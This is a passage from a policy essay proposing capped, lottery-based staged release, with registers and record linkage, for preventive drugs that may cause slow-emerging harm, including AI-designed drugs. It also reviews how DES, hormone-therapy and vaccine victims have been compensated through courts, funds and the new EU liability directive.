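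A sensible rule would apply the scheme when large numbers of healthy people are likely to take a product and at least one of the other four features is present. Off-label users have to count, or a company could avoid the scheme by first seeking approval for a rare disease. The rule would cover DES, the hormone pill, pEVAC-PS and rentosertib as an ageing drug, but not rentosertib for lung fibrosis or zasocitinib. It would also cover most new vaccines, so the length of each stage should depend on what people lose by waiting, and a pandemic vaccine might complete all the stages in months.

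Regulators should record which AI model designed each drug, so that if one drug turns out to cause a slow-emerging harm, they can find others designed by the same model.

### Adaptive licensing and its critics

The best-known plan for releasing drugs in stages is adaptive licensing, which Hans-Georg Eichler of the EMA and his colleagues set out in *Adaptive licensing* (2012). They objected that approval moves a drug from experimental to fully trusted in a single day. Under their plan, a regulator would license a drug for a small group, collect evidence, and widen or narrow the licence, repeatedly if necessary.

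*From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways* (Eichler, Baird and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes a drug's inherent risk (the chance that it injures a user) from its realised risk (the number of people it injures). Monitoring can't change the inherent risk, but releasing the drug slowly and acting on early evidence can greatly reduce the realised risk.

The plan was mainly for patients without a good treatment, who would get a drug sooner because the first licence would often rest on smaller trials. A preventive drug for healthy people should not get this earlier licence. It should meet the ordinary standard of evidence before anyone buys it, and the number of users should then grow slowly, as in the plan.

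Eichler and colleagues argue that the urgency of a treatment doesn't depend on how fast the disease progresses. With each year of delay, another year's worth of patients passes the point where the drug could have helped them, whether they have advanced skin cancer or high cholesterol. This argument is good for drugs that work quickly but weaker for a preventive pill, because someone about to have a heart attack would gain little from a drug that takes ten years to protect the arteries.

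Their hardest case is Alzheimer's disease. Treatment may have to begin 15 to 20 years before symptoms, and a placebo trial of that length is impractical. They conclude that regulators would have to license such drugs on surrogate endpoints and accept more uncertainty at first, provided regulators can withdraw the drug later. Users would feel well and might take the drug for decades, which is when slow harm is most dangerous. Staged release would expose fewer people to that risk, but regulators would still need a reliable way to find the harm.

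Eichler and colleagues are too optimistic about how early harms are detected. They note that doctors took about 10,000 cases to connect thalidomide with malformations, but only three to connect the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab with a rare brain infection. Swedish regulators began investigating narcolepsy after Pandemrix vaccination when they had received just six reports. But the number of reports doesn't show how many people had been injured, and in Finland clinics had given nearly all the doses for young people before anyone suspected the vaccine. All three harms were also unusual enough for doctors to notice. Eichler and colleagues concede that regulators are still poor at detecting small increases in common problems, such as heart attacks in people with diabetes.

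Davis, Lexchin and colleagues attacked the plan in *"Adaptive pathways" to drug authorisation* (BMJ, 2016). They cited evaluations of drugs given conditional approval in Europe, which found that the follow-up studies took a median of four years and that half finished only after substantial delays. Their most alarming example is bedaquiline, a drug for resistant tuberculosis. The EMA approved it in 2014 on a surrogate endpoint, although trial data suggested a fivefold increase in deaths, and gave the company until 2022 to report on long-term mortality.

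Their example of pioglitazone, a diabetes drug, is closer to the problem of slow harm. Animal studies and a later trial suggested that it might cause bladder cancer. More than a dozen observational studies then had conflicting results, and the drug stayed on sale in many countries. Health Action International's *Adaptive licensing or adaptive pathways* adds that companies often fail to honour their commitments after approval, so a harmful drug can reach many people before anyone withdraws it.

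These are strong objections to approving drugs on less evidence, but much weaker objections to a slow rollout after a full set of trials. Late studies would also be less of a problem if a company couldn't sell to more people until it delivered the results.

A European pilot of staged release, which began in 2014, showed that companies and regulators can agree on a plan, but it ended too early to show whether staged release protects people. EMA's *Adaptive pathways* reports that companies submitted 62 proposals, most of which the agency considered unsuitable. It chose 18 for detailed meetings, and six went on to formal joint advice from the EMA and the bodies that assess medicines for health systems. Davis and colleagues point out that the pilot ended before any of the drugs had received a licence.

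### A staged scheme, step by step

Adaptive licensing limits a drug to a type of patient, which works badly when the users are millions of healthy people. In *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, the economist Charles Manski proposed limiting the quantity sold instead. The FDA would let a company sell up to a fixed amount of a promising drug for a fixed time while longer trials run, and would adjust the amount as results come in. Manski would prefer to assign the entire patient population at random to the new drug or the existing treatment, and regards the cap as second best. He leaves open how the licences would work in practice and how they would affect innovation.

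A scheme for a new anti-ageing pill could combine these ideas in six steps:

1. The regulator caps the number of users. A lottery divides volunteers into a group that starts the pill now and a comparison group that doesn't.
2. Pharmacies supply the pill only to people on a register, which records doses and dates.
3. Participants give blood at the start and every few years, and a laboratory freezes part of each sample.
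4. Staff match the register with cancer, birth and death records every year.
5. Follow-up continues after people stop taking the pill, and it includes their children.
6. Before the first dose, the regulator publishes the results that would raise the cap, keep it in place or stop sales.

The caps could look like this, although the right numbers would differ from one product to another:

| Stage | Years since the first users started | Most people on the pill | Needed to move on |
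|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 3 | About 10,900, with as many in the comparison group | Clear benefit, acceptable early harms and nearly complete follow-up |
| 2 | 3 to 10 | 100,000 | No serious late harm in the first group by year ten |
| 3 | After 10 | No cap | Follow-up continues, and the regulator can restore the cap |

The lottery gives a fair comparison and partly answers the objection that a cap creates unequal access. If the company sold the places to the highest bidders, rich people would get the pill first, which would bias the comparison because they tend to live longer anyway. A lottery can't make the pill affordable, so the company or a public body would have to supply it free during the first stage. Early access also has a drawback, since the first users take most of the risk.

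### How many people the first stage needs

Suppose a disease strikes 1 in 1,000 people a year, and the pill doubles that rate, but only after eight years. The formula used earlier gives the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling with equal groups:

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 2)² ≈ 65 cases

After year eight, the yearly rate is 2 in 1,000 on the pill and 1 in 1,000 in the comparison group, or 1.5 on average. Collecting 65 cases therefore takes about 43,500 person-years. All of them have to fall after the latency, because before then the groups don't differ. A larger study gets there sooner:

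| People in both groups together | Years of follow-up after the latency | Year the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 43,500 | 1 | 9 |
| 21,750 | 2 | 10 |
| 8,700 | 5 | 13 |
| 4,350 | 10 | 18 |

A first stage of 21,750 people seems reasonable, since doubling it to 43,500 gains only a year. That is somewhat larger than the WHI's combined-pill trial. A stage of this size would still have a one in five chance of missing a true doubling, and it would be far too small to detect subtler harms. Detecting the harm from the invented pill described earlier, which raises a disease from 20 to 25 cases per 10,000, would take about 280,000 person-years, or 13 years of follow-up after the latency at this size.

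These sizes also assume that people follow their assigned treatment for ten years, which healthy volunteers may not do. Suppose 20% of the treated group never take the pill, and 20% of the comparison group get it elsewhere from the start. The rates become 1.8 and 1.2 per 1,000, so the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. Researchers would need about 190 cases instead of 65, and almost three times as many person-years.

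A delayed start would make it easier to keep the comparison group, because many volunteers who would refuse a ten-year placebo would probably accept a five-year wait. Suppose the comparison group receives the pill five years after the first group, and the harm appears eight years after a person's first dose. The first group is at extra risk from year eight and the comparison group only from year 13. Researchers therefore have five years in which to compare them, even though everyone is taking the pill by then. The comparison also works for a longer latency, although the answer comes later. The result is less clear if the latency varies a lot between people.

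### How much harm the cap prevents

Suppose the pill's extra risk lasts for two years and stopping the pill doesn't remove it. Each user then has a 2 in 1,000 chance of injury. If the pill gained 2 million new users a year without a cap, and researchers found the harm in year ten, the formula for harm already caused gives 40,000 injuries. Caps change the total in proportion:

| Release | People who have started by year ten | Injuries already caused |
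|---|---|---|
| No cap | 20 million | 40,000 |
| Cap of 1 million | 1 million | 2,000 |
| Cap of 100,000 | 100,000 | 200 |
| First group only | 10,900 | 22 |

Under the three-stage scheme, the total is 200 people. Most joined in year three or later, so their eight-year latency has not yet passed. If stopping the pill removes the danger, they can all avoid the injury, and the total stays close to 22.

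The cap makes millions of people wait up to ten years for a pill that may be safe. That delay is justified if the drug's benefit is small or unproven, but the regulator should use a much larger cap or a shorter second stage for a drug that clearly prevents many deaths.

No cap can last long enough for every harm to appear. Suppose a harm takes 20 years to emerge, sales open to everyone in year ten, and researchers detect the harm in year 22. By then, 24 million people have started the pill since general sales began, compared with 44 million without a cap, so the scheme roughly halves the harm in this example. The first group also started ten years before everyone else, so the earliest ordinary customers are only in their twelfth year when the warning comes. If stopping helps, nearly all ordinary customers can still benefit.

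### Two vaccines released by lottery

The rollout of the malaria vaccine RTS,S is the best example of a staged release by a government programme. A trial of more than 15,000 children had found unexplained excesses of meningitis and cerebral malaria in vaccinated children, and possibly more deaths among vaccinated girls. In 2019, Ghana, Kenya and Malawi began using the vaccine in only some areas, to check these signals before wider use. *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024) describes how an independent statistician helped randomly divide 158 areas of about 100,000 people each. A community representative in each country made the final draw from a list of balanced allocations.

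The researchers had calculated in advance that two years would give them a 90% chance of detecting each danger if it was as large as in the trial. By April 2021, 652,673 children had received at least one dose. Cerebral malaria was about equally common in both sets of areas (rate ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.74), and the vaccine's effect on deaths was similar for girls and boys. The rate ratio for meningitis was 0.63, but the confidence interval was 0.22 to 1.79, so a moderate increase remained possible. Deaths from all causes except injury were 9% lower where children could get the vaccine. In October 2021 the WHO recommended the vaccine for all areas with moderate or high malaria transmission.

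Schellenberg, Hamel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing safety in the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine implementation programme* that side-effect reports could not have settled the question. Doctors report illnesses that follow a dose by coincidence, and these reports come only from areas that use the vaccine, so a safe product can look dangerous.

Because of the lottery, children in the comparison areas went without a vaccine that seems to have saved lives. The results show that staged release can work on a national scale, but they cover only two years, so they don't show that it can find a harm that takes ten years to appear.

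Between 1986 and 1990, The Gambia introduced the hepatitis B vaccine in different areas at different times, in random order. Of 124,577 infants, 58,803 received the vaccine. The main aim was to prevent liver cancer decades later, and the country set up a national cancer registry in 1986 to track whether it did, according to *20-Years of Population-Based Cancer Registration in Hepatitis B and Liver Cancer Prevention* (Bah, Carrieri and colleagues, 2013).

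In the Gambian study, the hepatitis B vaccine worked very well against long-term infection. But *Efficacy and effectiveness of infant vaccination against chronic hepatitis B* (Peto, Mendy and colleagues, 2014) reports that when researchers tested 2,670 young adults in 2007 and 2008, they could reliably match only 753 (28%) to their childhood vaccination records. At that rate, a study needs about three and a half times as many participants to get the same number of matched records. Montesano (2011), in *Preventing primary liver cancer*, expected results on cancer from 2017, but a later review, *The Global Impact of Hepatitis B Vaccination on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, found that researchers had not yet reported them. The Gambian study was looking for a benefit, but researchers looking for a slow harm would have the same problem matching people to records.

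### Registers, frozen blood and linked records

Matching is far easier in countries that give every resident an identity number. In Finland, researchers followed young women from trials of vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. After about four years of clinic visits, they used the women's identity numbers to look for diagnoses in the national cancer registry. *Head-to-head comparison of two human papillomavirus vaccines* covers 15 years after vaccination and 229,020 person-years, including an unvaccinated comparison group. *Human papillomavirus vaccine efficacy against invasive, HPV-positive cancers* reports up to 17 years of follow-up. The researchers were looking for cancers the vaccines prevented, but the same method could show which cancers a product causes.

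The United States has no national health number, so researchers there have to match people's records in other ways. *Linking clinical trial data with real-world data for enhanced clinical evidence generation* (Meinecke, Diaz-Decaro and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns details such as a name and date of birth into a code. A trial and an insurer that both use the software can match their records without showing each other the names. The paper warns that people with gaps in their insurance may be missing from the records and may differ from those who are included. Participants need to know from the start how researchers will use their records. It seems fair to offer the scarce early places only to people who agree to that use.

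The register has to include everyone who takes the pill, whatever the doctor prescribed it for. The FDA set a precedent in 1998, when it approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy and required a register of every patient. But a strict limit on who may take a drug is harder to enforce than a register. Eichler and colleagues admit that such a limit conflicts with the American practice of letting doctors prescribe approved drugs off-label. In Europe, *Payers' Views of the Changes* describes restrictions on use as essential but criticizes the EMA for leaving it "very unclear" how to enforce them. Several countries have no legal power to limit what doctors prescribe.

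Health insurers can discourage off-label use by refusing to pay, but that would do little to limit use of an anti-ageing pill, which most people would buy with their own money. The limit would therefore have to apply to supply, with the manufacturer shipping only to pharmacies that check the register.

Some people would still buy the pill abroad or online. They would take the risk without adding to the evidence, and if any of them were in the comparison group, a real harm would look smaller than it is. A register shared between countries would help, but a company could still launch the pill wherever the rules were loosest.

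Researchers can detect some of these purchases by testing the comparison group's frozen blood for the drug. Frozen blood can also help them find early signs of a slow harm. If 65 people develop the disease in year nine or ten, researchers can thaw their old samples and those of perhaps 130 healthy participants, and look for differences that existed years earlier. They don't have to test all 21,750 people or guess in advance what to measure. UK Biobank already stores blood on a much larger scale. The samples may contain no useful sign, and any marker found this way would need testing in other people, so this part of the scheme is inexpensive but shouldn't be relied on as a safeguard.

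### What happens when people stop, or studies run late

Follow-up should continue after someone stops taking the pill. In the WHI trials, the extra risk of breast cancer persisted after treatment ended, although the extra risk of clots faded. People may also stop because they feel unwell, so excluding them from follow-up would make the pill look safer than it is.

Teriparatide, Eli Lilly's injection for osteoporosis, shows that a company can complete a very long safety study. *Teriparatide and Osteosarcoma Risk* (Krege, Gilsenan and colleagues, 2022) reports that, because rats on high doses had developed osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, the FDA approved the drug with a boxed warning, a lifetime limit of two years' use, and a requirement to study the risk in people. Researchers then spent 15 years finding adults with osteosarcoma through American cancer registries and asking them, or their relatives,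 whether they had taken teriparatide. *The US Postmarketing Surveillance Study of Adult Osteosarcoma and Teriparatide* (Andrews, Gilsenan and colleagues, 2012) reports that they identified 1,448 cases in the first seven years.

The final report, *Teriparatide Did Not Increase Adult Osteosarcoma Incidence*, found no increase, and the FDA later removed the boxed warning. An earlier analysis of interviews with 1,173 osteosarcoma patients had found three who had taken teriparatide, about as many as expected by chance, according to *Review of Current Real-World Experience with Teriparatide as Treatment of Osteoporosis*.

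A separate register of people taking teriparatide had recorded no osteosarcomas in 242,782 person-years by 2018. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the disease is so rare that researchers would have expected fewer than one case if the drug had no effect. They hoped at best to detect a fourfold increase, while the interviews could detect a threefold one. That is good enough for osteosarcoma, because three times a tiny risk is still tiny. The same methods would be useless for breast cancer, where a 25% increase matters. The FDA limited how long each patient could take the drug but did not limit the number of patients.

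Many required studies finish late or not at all, partly because the company can sell the drug to everyone in the meantime. If the results are late or researchers have lost track of too many people, the cap should stay where it is. A company that wants 2 million customers would then have a strong reason to finish on time.

The company would also have a reason to lobby for a higher cap, and the regulator might give in. Davis and colleagues argue that when regulators fail to act on evidence of harm, it is usually because they tolerate too much harm, not because they lack powers. Publishing the conditions in advance won't prevent that, but it makes it easier to see if the regulator relaxes them. An early agreement set out how the malaria programme's results would inform the WHO's decision, and independent experts reviewed the safety data every six months. The WHI had also fixed its stopping limit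 for breast cancer in advance.

| Element | Where somebody has tried it | What is still only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Early and delayed release by lottery | Hepatitis B vaccine in the Gambia, RTS,S in three countries | Doing the same with a pill for healthy adults |
| Cap on the number of users | Only indirectly, through limits on where a vaccine is available | A sales limit like Manski's |
| Register of every user | Thalidomide in the United States | A register for a popular preventive pill |
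| Frozen blood | UK Biobank | Requiring samples as a condition of release |
| Linkage to cancer records | HPV vaccine trials in Finland | Routine linkage that also covers users' children |
| Follow-up for 15 years or more | Teriparatide, gene therapy | The same for all preventive drugs that meet the trigger |
| Conditions fixed in advance | RTS,S, the WHI trials | A cap that stays until the results arrive |

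### DES under the scheme

Suppose the scheme had existed in 1947, when the FDA approved DES for use in pregnancy. DES would have met the trigger, and the first condition for raising the cap would have been proof that it prevented miscarriages. Women in the Chicago trial took their tablets for 15 weeks on average, so a trial that began in 1947 could have reported by about 1950. It would have found no benefit. Under the scheme, at most 10,900 women would have taken DES in pregnancy, compared with the perhaps 2 million who actually took it in the United States alone.

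The scheme would have prevented nearly all the harm without detecting any of it. A rule requiring companies to prove a benefit would have prevented as much, even without a register or frozen blood samples.

DES would be a harder test of the scheme if it had prevented miscarriages. It would have passed the first stage, and no regulator would have kept an effective treatment from most women for 20 years. The 10,900 women in the first group would have had about 5,000 daughters, and at a risk of 1 in 1,000, about five of them would have developed clear-cell cancer, mostly in the late 1960s. Researchers would have expected about 0.1 cases at ordinary rates, so they would have recognised the problem, but only a few years before the Boston doctors did. By then DES would have been in general use for over a decade.

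The scheme would have been better at detecting the more common harms. Among women who had given birth, 53% of DES daughters had a premature baby, compared with 18% of unexposed women. Detecting a difference that large takes about 25 mothers in each group, so linked birth records could have revealed it by the early 1970s, as soon as enough daughters had children.

The scheme could also have settled whether DES causes breast cancer. Researchers need about 87 cases to detect a hazard ratio of 1.82. Five thousand exposed daughters and as many unexposed ones would have had about 300 cases between the ages of 40 and 55, so researchers would probably have had an answer in the 1990s. This assumes that someone tracked the daughters for more than 40 years, in a country that had no national cancer records when they were born. Even then, the scheme would have missed the much smaller increase imagined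 earlier, from 22 to 23 cases per 1,000 women, which would take about 16,000 cases to detect.

### Hormone therapy under the scheme

If the scheme had begun for the combined hormone pill in 1980 with 21,750 women, and the pill had the same effects as in the WHI, researchers would have seen more blood clots and no protection for the heart by about 1983. The pill would then have failed as a preventive drug before it became popular for that purpose.

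Breast cancer would not have stopped the rollout at the first stage, because after three years in the WHI trial there were slightly fewer cases on the hormone pill than on placebo. Detecting the eventual increase takes about 680 cases. The WHI recorded 361 cases in roughly 93,000 person-years, so 680 would take about 175,000 person-years, or eight years of following 21,750 women. The warning would have come in about 1988, some 14 years before the actual one in 2002. In each of those years, at nine extra cases per 10,000 women, there were about 900 extra breast cancers for every million women on the pill.

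The scheme would have been much harder on women with severe hot flushes, for whom the pill works within weeks. A cap of 100,000 would have left most of them without it until 1990. They had far more to gain than women who felt well, so it would have been better to exempt them from the cap but keep them on the register. Some doctors would then have recorded mild symptoms as severe to get their patients the pill, but that seems more acceptable than denying treatment to women whose flushes keep them awake.

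The first group would also need to resemble the eventual users. The WHI's participants were 63 years old on average, which is why people still argue about what its results mean for women of 50. Younger women have fewer heart attacks and cancers, so a study of them would have to be larger or longer, but its results would apply to the women deciding whether to start treatment.

Oestrogen alone would have needed a separate study, since it had the opposite effect on breast cancer, and patches would have needed a third. Under the ten-year scheme, oestrogen alone might well have looked fairly safe apart from strokes and clots. The WHI researchers reported the doubling of ovarian cancer only in 2024, more than 25 years after the women joined the trial. On the same timetable, women who started oestrogen in 1980 would have learned of it after 2005, about 15 years after the cap ended.

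## Who pays when harm appears decades later?

Suppose one of those women developed ovarian cancer and wanted compensation. In most countries she would have to prove who made her pills and that the pills probably caused the cancer, and she would have to sue before a legal deadline. All three get harder with each year the cancer takes to appear.

### How a claim falls apart

Sandra Smith was born in Chicago in 1953 and had surgery for clear-cell cancer of the vagina in 1978. The Illinois Supreme Court's opinion in *Smith v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1990) describes her attempt to find out which company made the DES her mother had taken. The clinic dispensed drugs by number, and "Tab 98" was a 25-milligram DES tablet. By the time Smith sued, the doctor and the person who bought the clinic's drugs had died. The surviving records named suppliers but did not link any of them to her mother's tablets. Drug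 companies only had to keep their records for five years.

As many as 300 companies had made DES, and many had since closed or merged. Smith sued 138 of them. It turned out that she had not sued 63 of the 81 companies that had sold tablets of the right strength at the time.

The deadline to sue can also pass before the injury appears. Mindy Hymowitz was born in December 1954, and New York law gave her until December 1975 to sue. Her cancer appeared in 1979, according to the trial judge in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly*. She could sue only because a 1986 state law reopened expired DES claims for one year. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported an estimate that the law would eventually lead to 800 cases.

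When the disease is common, even perfect records may not be enough. If a drug has a hazard ratio of *HR*, the share of users' cases that it caused is roughly

(*HR* − 1) ÷ *HR*

Courts usually ask whether the drug more likely than not caused the disease. The share of users' cases caused by a drug can be estimated as (relative risk − 1) / relative risk, which exceeds half only when the relative risk is above 2. DES daughters developed clear-cell cancer at 39 times the expected rate, so the estimated share is 97%. For breast cancer in women taking the combined hormone pill, the hazard ratio was 1.24, so the share is 19%. The formula can understate the drug's role if the drug made some cancers appear sooner, but a typical user of the pill with breast cancer would still struggle to meet the courts' test.

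Some women won compensation anyway. Pfizer, which had bought the hormone pill's manufacturer, had paid nearly $900 million in settlements by 2012. The women's lawyers could argue that long-term users faced a higher risk than the trial's average, and a large company still existed to pay compensation.

### Dividing the bill by market share

Judith Sindell, another DES daughter, could not identify the manufacturer either. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), four of the seven judges on the Supreme Court of California let her case go ahead.

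The judges in the DES case started from an older case in which two hunters had carelessly fired towards a man and one of them hit him in the eye. He couldn't tell whose shot it was, so the court held both liable unless one could prove the shot wasn't his. This precedent did not quite fit DES because both hunters were in court, but only five of about 200 DES manufacturers were, so the responsible company might well be missing.

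The judges avoided this problem by considering companies' shares of sales rather than the number of companies. Sindell said that Eli Lilly and five or six others had made 90% of the DES on the market. If so, there was only a 10% chance that the company responsible was outside that group. A woman who sued companies with a "substantial" share of the market would no longer have to identify the one that made her mother's pills. Each company would pay a portion of her damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made those pills.

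The judges thought that negligent companies should bear the cost rather than an innocent victim, and that the companies could insure against it and spread it through their prices. They also held that the companies had helped make the proof unavailable by selling a drug whose effects took years to appear.

Suppose 100 daughters each have damages of $1 million. Companies A, B and C sold 90% of the DES, and the companies that sold the rest no longer exist:

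| Company | Market share | Pays if every pill can be traced | Pays under market-share liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50 × $1 million = $50 million | 100 × $0.5 million = $50 million |
| B | 30% | 30 × $1 million = $30 million | 100 × $0.3 million = $30 million |
| C | 10% | 10 × $1 million = $10 million | 100 × $0.1 million = $10 million |
| Closed companies | 10% | Nothing | Nothing |

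Each company pays for about as much harm as it caused. The daughters share the shortfall, so each gets $900,000. With perfect records, 90 of them would get $1 million and ten would get nothing. The California Supreme Court confirmed in 1988 that the surviving companies do not have to cover the missing 10%.

The three dissenting judges objected that a company could have to pay a woman whom it had very probably not injured. That is true of each individual case, but it is much less troubling across all of them, provided the market shares are accurate and every company's pills were equally dangerous. Accurate market shares were hard to establish, since the companies said that no sales figures existed, and DES also had uses outside pregnancy.

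By 1990 only four states had adopted some form of market-share liability for DES, each with different rules. New York used national sales and made a company pay even if it could prove that a particular woman's mother had not taken its pills. In Wisconsin, one company could have to pay all the damages. Iowa's highest court called the idea a court-built insurance plan and said it was a matter for legislators. Missouri's highest court worried that it would discourage research without making products safer, because careful companies would pay along with careless ones. This objection is weak for DES, since every company sold the same molecule and could have avoided paying by not selling it to pregnant women, but it is much stronger for products that differ in quality.

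Illinois also rejected market-share liability, in Smith's own case (Zitzer and Ginsberg, 1991, *Illinois Rejects Market Share Liability*). Courts have mostly refused to extend it to other products. It would rarely be needed for a new AI-discovered drug, because a patented drug normally has one seller until the patent expires. Users are more likely to have trouble proving that the drug harmed them, or finding a company that still exists.

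### The Dutch DES fund

In the Netherlands, six women sued about ten drug companies in 1985. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that they did not have to show which company had made the DES their mothers took, and the two sides began negotiating. The companies and their insurers wanted a guarantee that nobody could sue them again over DES. The talks stalled until parliament passed a law on mass settlements in 2005, according to *Dutch Treat* (2011). The law lets a court make a settlement binding on all victims except those who opt out.

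The settlement contract, Rechtspraak.nl's *Vaststellingsovereenkomst* (2005), set aside €38 million from the companies and insurers. Women who had taken DES in pregnancy, and their daughters and sons, could claim for conditions that doctors generally accepted as linked to the drug. They did not have to prove beyond doubt that DES had caused their condition, and the companies gave up the defence that a claim was too old. The fund, which runs until at least the end of 2033, reserved €2.3 million for conditions that doctors might later link to DES.

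The fund paid out much less than its designers expected. In the 2013 actuarial review *Actuariële berekening*, Hooper counted 4,752 payments worth €15.2 million by the end of 2012, compared with a forecast of 9,161 payments worth €27.6 million. The average payment was about €3,200, but nearly half the money went to 53 women whose clear-cell cancer had returned or spread, who received about €136,000 each. The forecast may have been too high, or many people may not have known they could claim.

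The surplus later went to people whom the original settlement had left out. *Beschikking van de meervoudige burgerlijke kamer van 24 juni 2014* (Gerechtshof Amsterdam, 2014) approved a second settlement of €20.5 million for grandchildren with disabilities caused by premature birth. At most 219 people were expected to qualify, which works out at about €94,000 each. The settlement reduced the payments because DES might not have caused the premature birth, and the premature birth might not have caused the disability.

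The Dutch fund handled late and uncertain harm better than the American courts did. But it did not begin paying until about thirty years after Dutch doctors had to stop giving DES to prevent pregnancy complications, and women who had taken the drug could claim only if they were still alive. It also depended on companies and insurers that still existed and were willing to pay.

### No-fault compensation for vaccines

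The United States set up its vaccine injury programme before such a disaster. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the market, and in 1986 Congress created a fund that pays victims without requiring them to prove negligence. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Victims must apply to the programme before they can sue a manufacturer.

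An official table lists injuries and the time within which each must appear, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours. If a case matches the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine was the cause. Someone with an unlisted injury has to show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. If a vaccine slightly raises the risk of a common disease, someone with that disease will find this as hard to prove here as in court.

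The deadline for a claim is three years from the first symptom, so a long latency does not by itself rule one out. But the deadline can pass before researchers discover the link. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that the three years run even if nobody yet knows that the vaccine could cause the illness. If officials later add the injury to the table, people have two years from that change to claim for injuries that occurred up to eight years before it.

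Eight years would have been long enough for the first DES daughters, whose doctors found the cause within about five, but too short for many women who developed breast cancer on the combined hormone pill long before the 2002 trial result. A separate American scheme for Covid vaccine injuries gave people only one year from the dose to apply, which excluded any harm that took longer to appear.

Britain's compensation scheme for nuclear workers handles common diseases better. If the chance that radiation caused a worker's cancer is between 20% and 50%, the worker gets part of the full payment. Similarly, everyone who developed the disease while taking the hypothetical pill described earlier could receive 20% of full damages. The total paid would match the harm the pill had caused, even though nobody could tell which users it had injured.

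### The new European rules

The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that a product was defective and injured them, but not that anyone was negligent. A company cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect on the leaflet.

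A victim has three years to sue once she knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, as it did under the old law. The new law extends this to 25 years if the injury appeared too slowly for her to sue in time. The law firm commentary Product Law Perspective (2026) advises companies to plan their insurance and record-keeping around the longer period.

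A 25-year limit on claims would cover a 45-year-old who starts a pill and develops cancer at 60. It would cover much less of the harm from DES. If a mother took tablets sold in 1950, her daughter's right to claim would have ended in 1975. A typical clear-cell cancer would have appeared by then, but many daughters would not yet have tried to have children.

The directive also makes the cause easier to prove. If the science is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court must presume the link once the victim shows that it is likely. The law's examples include the link between a medicine and an illness. But a 20% chance probably won't count as "likely".

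The most serious gap for slow harm is that the directive still lets a company avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could cover the harms that trials are too short to find. Countries may remove it for particular kinds of product, and preventive drugs for healthy people would be a good choice. Germany's older drug liability law, which the directive leaves in place, already does not allow it.

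### Who answers for an AI-discovered drug

Suppose one company builds a toxicity model, a start-up uses it to design a pill, and a large manufacturer buys the pill and sells it. If the pill turns out to cause cancer, the directive makes the manufacturer liable. The start-up may be liable too, because the law counts anyone who "develops" a product as a manufacturer. If both are liable, a victim can claim the full amount from either.

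The model's developer will probably not be liable. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and a company that supplies a defective component is liable for the harm it causes. But a component has to be integrated into the product or connected to it, and a pill contains no software. A victim would have to argue that the model was itself a defective product that injured her through the pill, and no court has yet considered that argument under the new law. The directive would not apply if the model was free, open-source software supplied non-commercially.

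This seems reasonable as long as the manufacturer can pay. It decided to sell the pill and was responsible for testing it, and it can agree in advance with the model's developer on how to share the cost. The main danger is that a small company sells the drug itself. If such companies have a 5% chance of closing each year, only about 36% of them (0.95²⁰) will still exist after 20 years. Others may be bought. Exscientia, one of the best-known AI drug companies, was founded in 2012 and became part of its rival Recursion in 2024. A buyer that takes over a whole company usually takes on its liabilities, but one that buys only a drug's patents may not.

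### Insurance, bonds and levies

The directive allows but does not require countries to set up funds, preferably without public money, to compensate victims when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. Money for victims and for the follow-up studies that would reveal the harm therefore has to be set aside while the drug is still being sold.

Compulsory insurance is the simplest way to fund compensation for harm that appears decades later. Germany has required it of drug companies since the 1970s, but the law limits total compensation for one drug to €120 million as a lump sum. If a drug injured 20,000 people, that would be €6,000 each. Many liability policies also cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so the cover ends when the company stops paying premiums. Insurers can raise their prices or withdraw when problems first appear, and they can't reliably price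 a harm that nobody has identified.

A bond is money that a company deposits before it starts selling and gets back if no harm appears. The money remains available to compensate people even if the company goes bankrupt. A bond large enough to pay 20,000 people €200,000 each would be €4 billion. If the company pays 5 percentage points more a year to raise that money than the deposit earns, the bond costs it €200 million a year, which few start-ups could afford.

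A bond makes much more sense for follow-up. At €100 per person per year, tracking the 21,750 people in the staged scheme described earlier for 25 years would cost about €54 million. The company could get the money back in instalments as it delivers results. If it went out of business or stopped the study, the regulator would use the remaining money to pay someone else to finish.

A levy on each user is better suited to compensation. Suppose a pill gains 2 million users a year for ten years, and there is a 10% chance that it injures 1 in 1,000 of them. At €200,000 per injury, the expected cost per user is

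0.10 × 0.001 × €200,000 = €20

A levy of €11 would be enough if it earned 3% a year above inflation for 20 years. That is a small addition to the price of a pill people take for years.

But a fund for this pill alone would be too small. Twenty million users paying €20 each would raise €400 million, while the injuries would cost €4 billion if the harm were real. Ten such pills sharing a fund would raise €4 billion, enough to cover the injuries from one harmful pill. Even if their risks were independent, there would be a 26% chance that two or more were harmful. If a shared blind spot had hidden harm in all ten, the fund would cover only a tenth of the €40 billion cost, and only governments could guarantee the rest.

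A flat levy also gives companies no reason to be careful, since the maker of the safest pill pays as much as the maker of the most dangerous. The rate could be higher for drugs with unfamiliar targets and fall as long-term results come in. The fund could also recover money from companies that hid evidence of harm.
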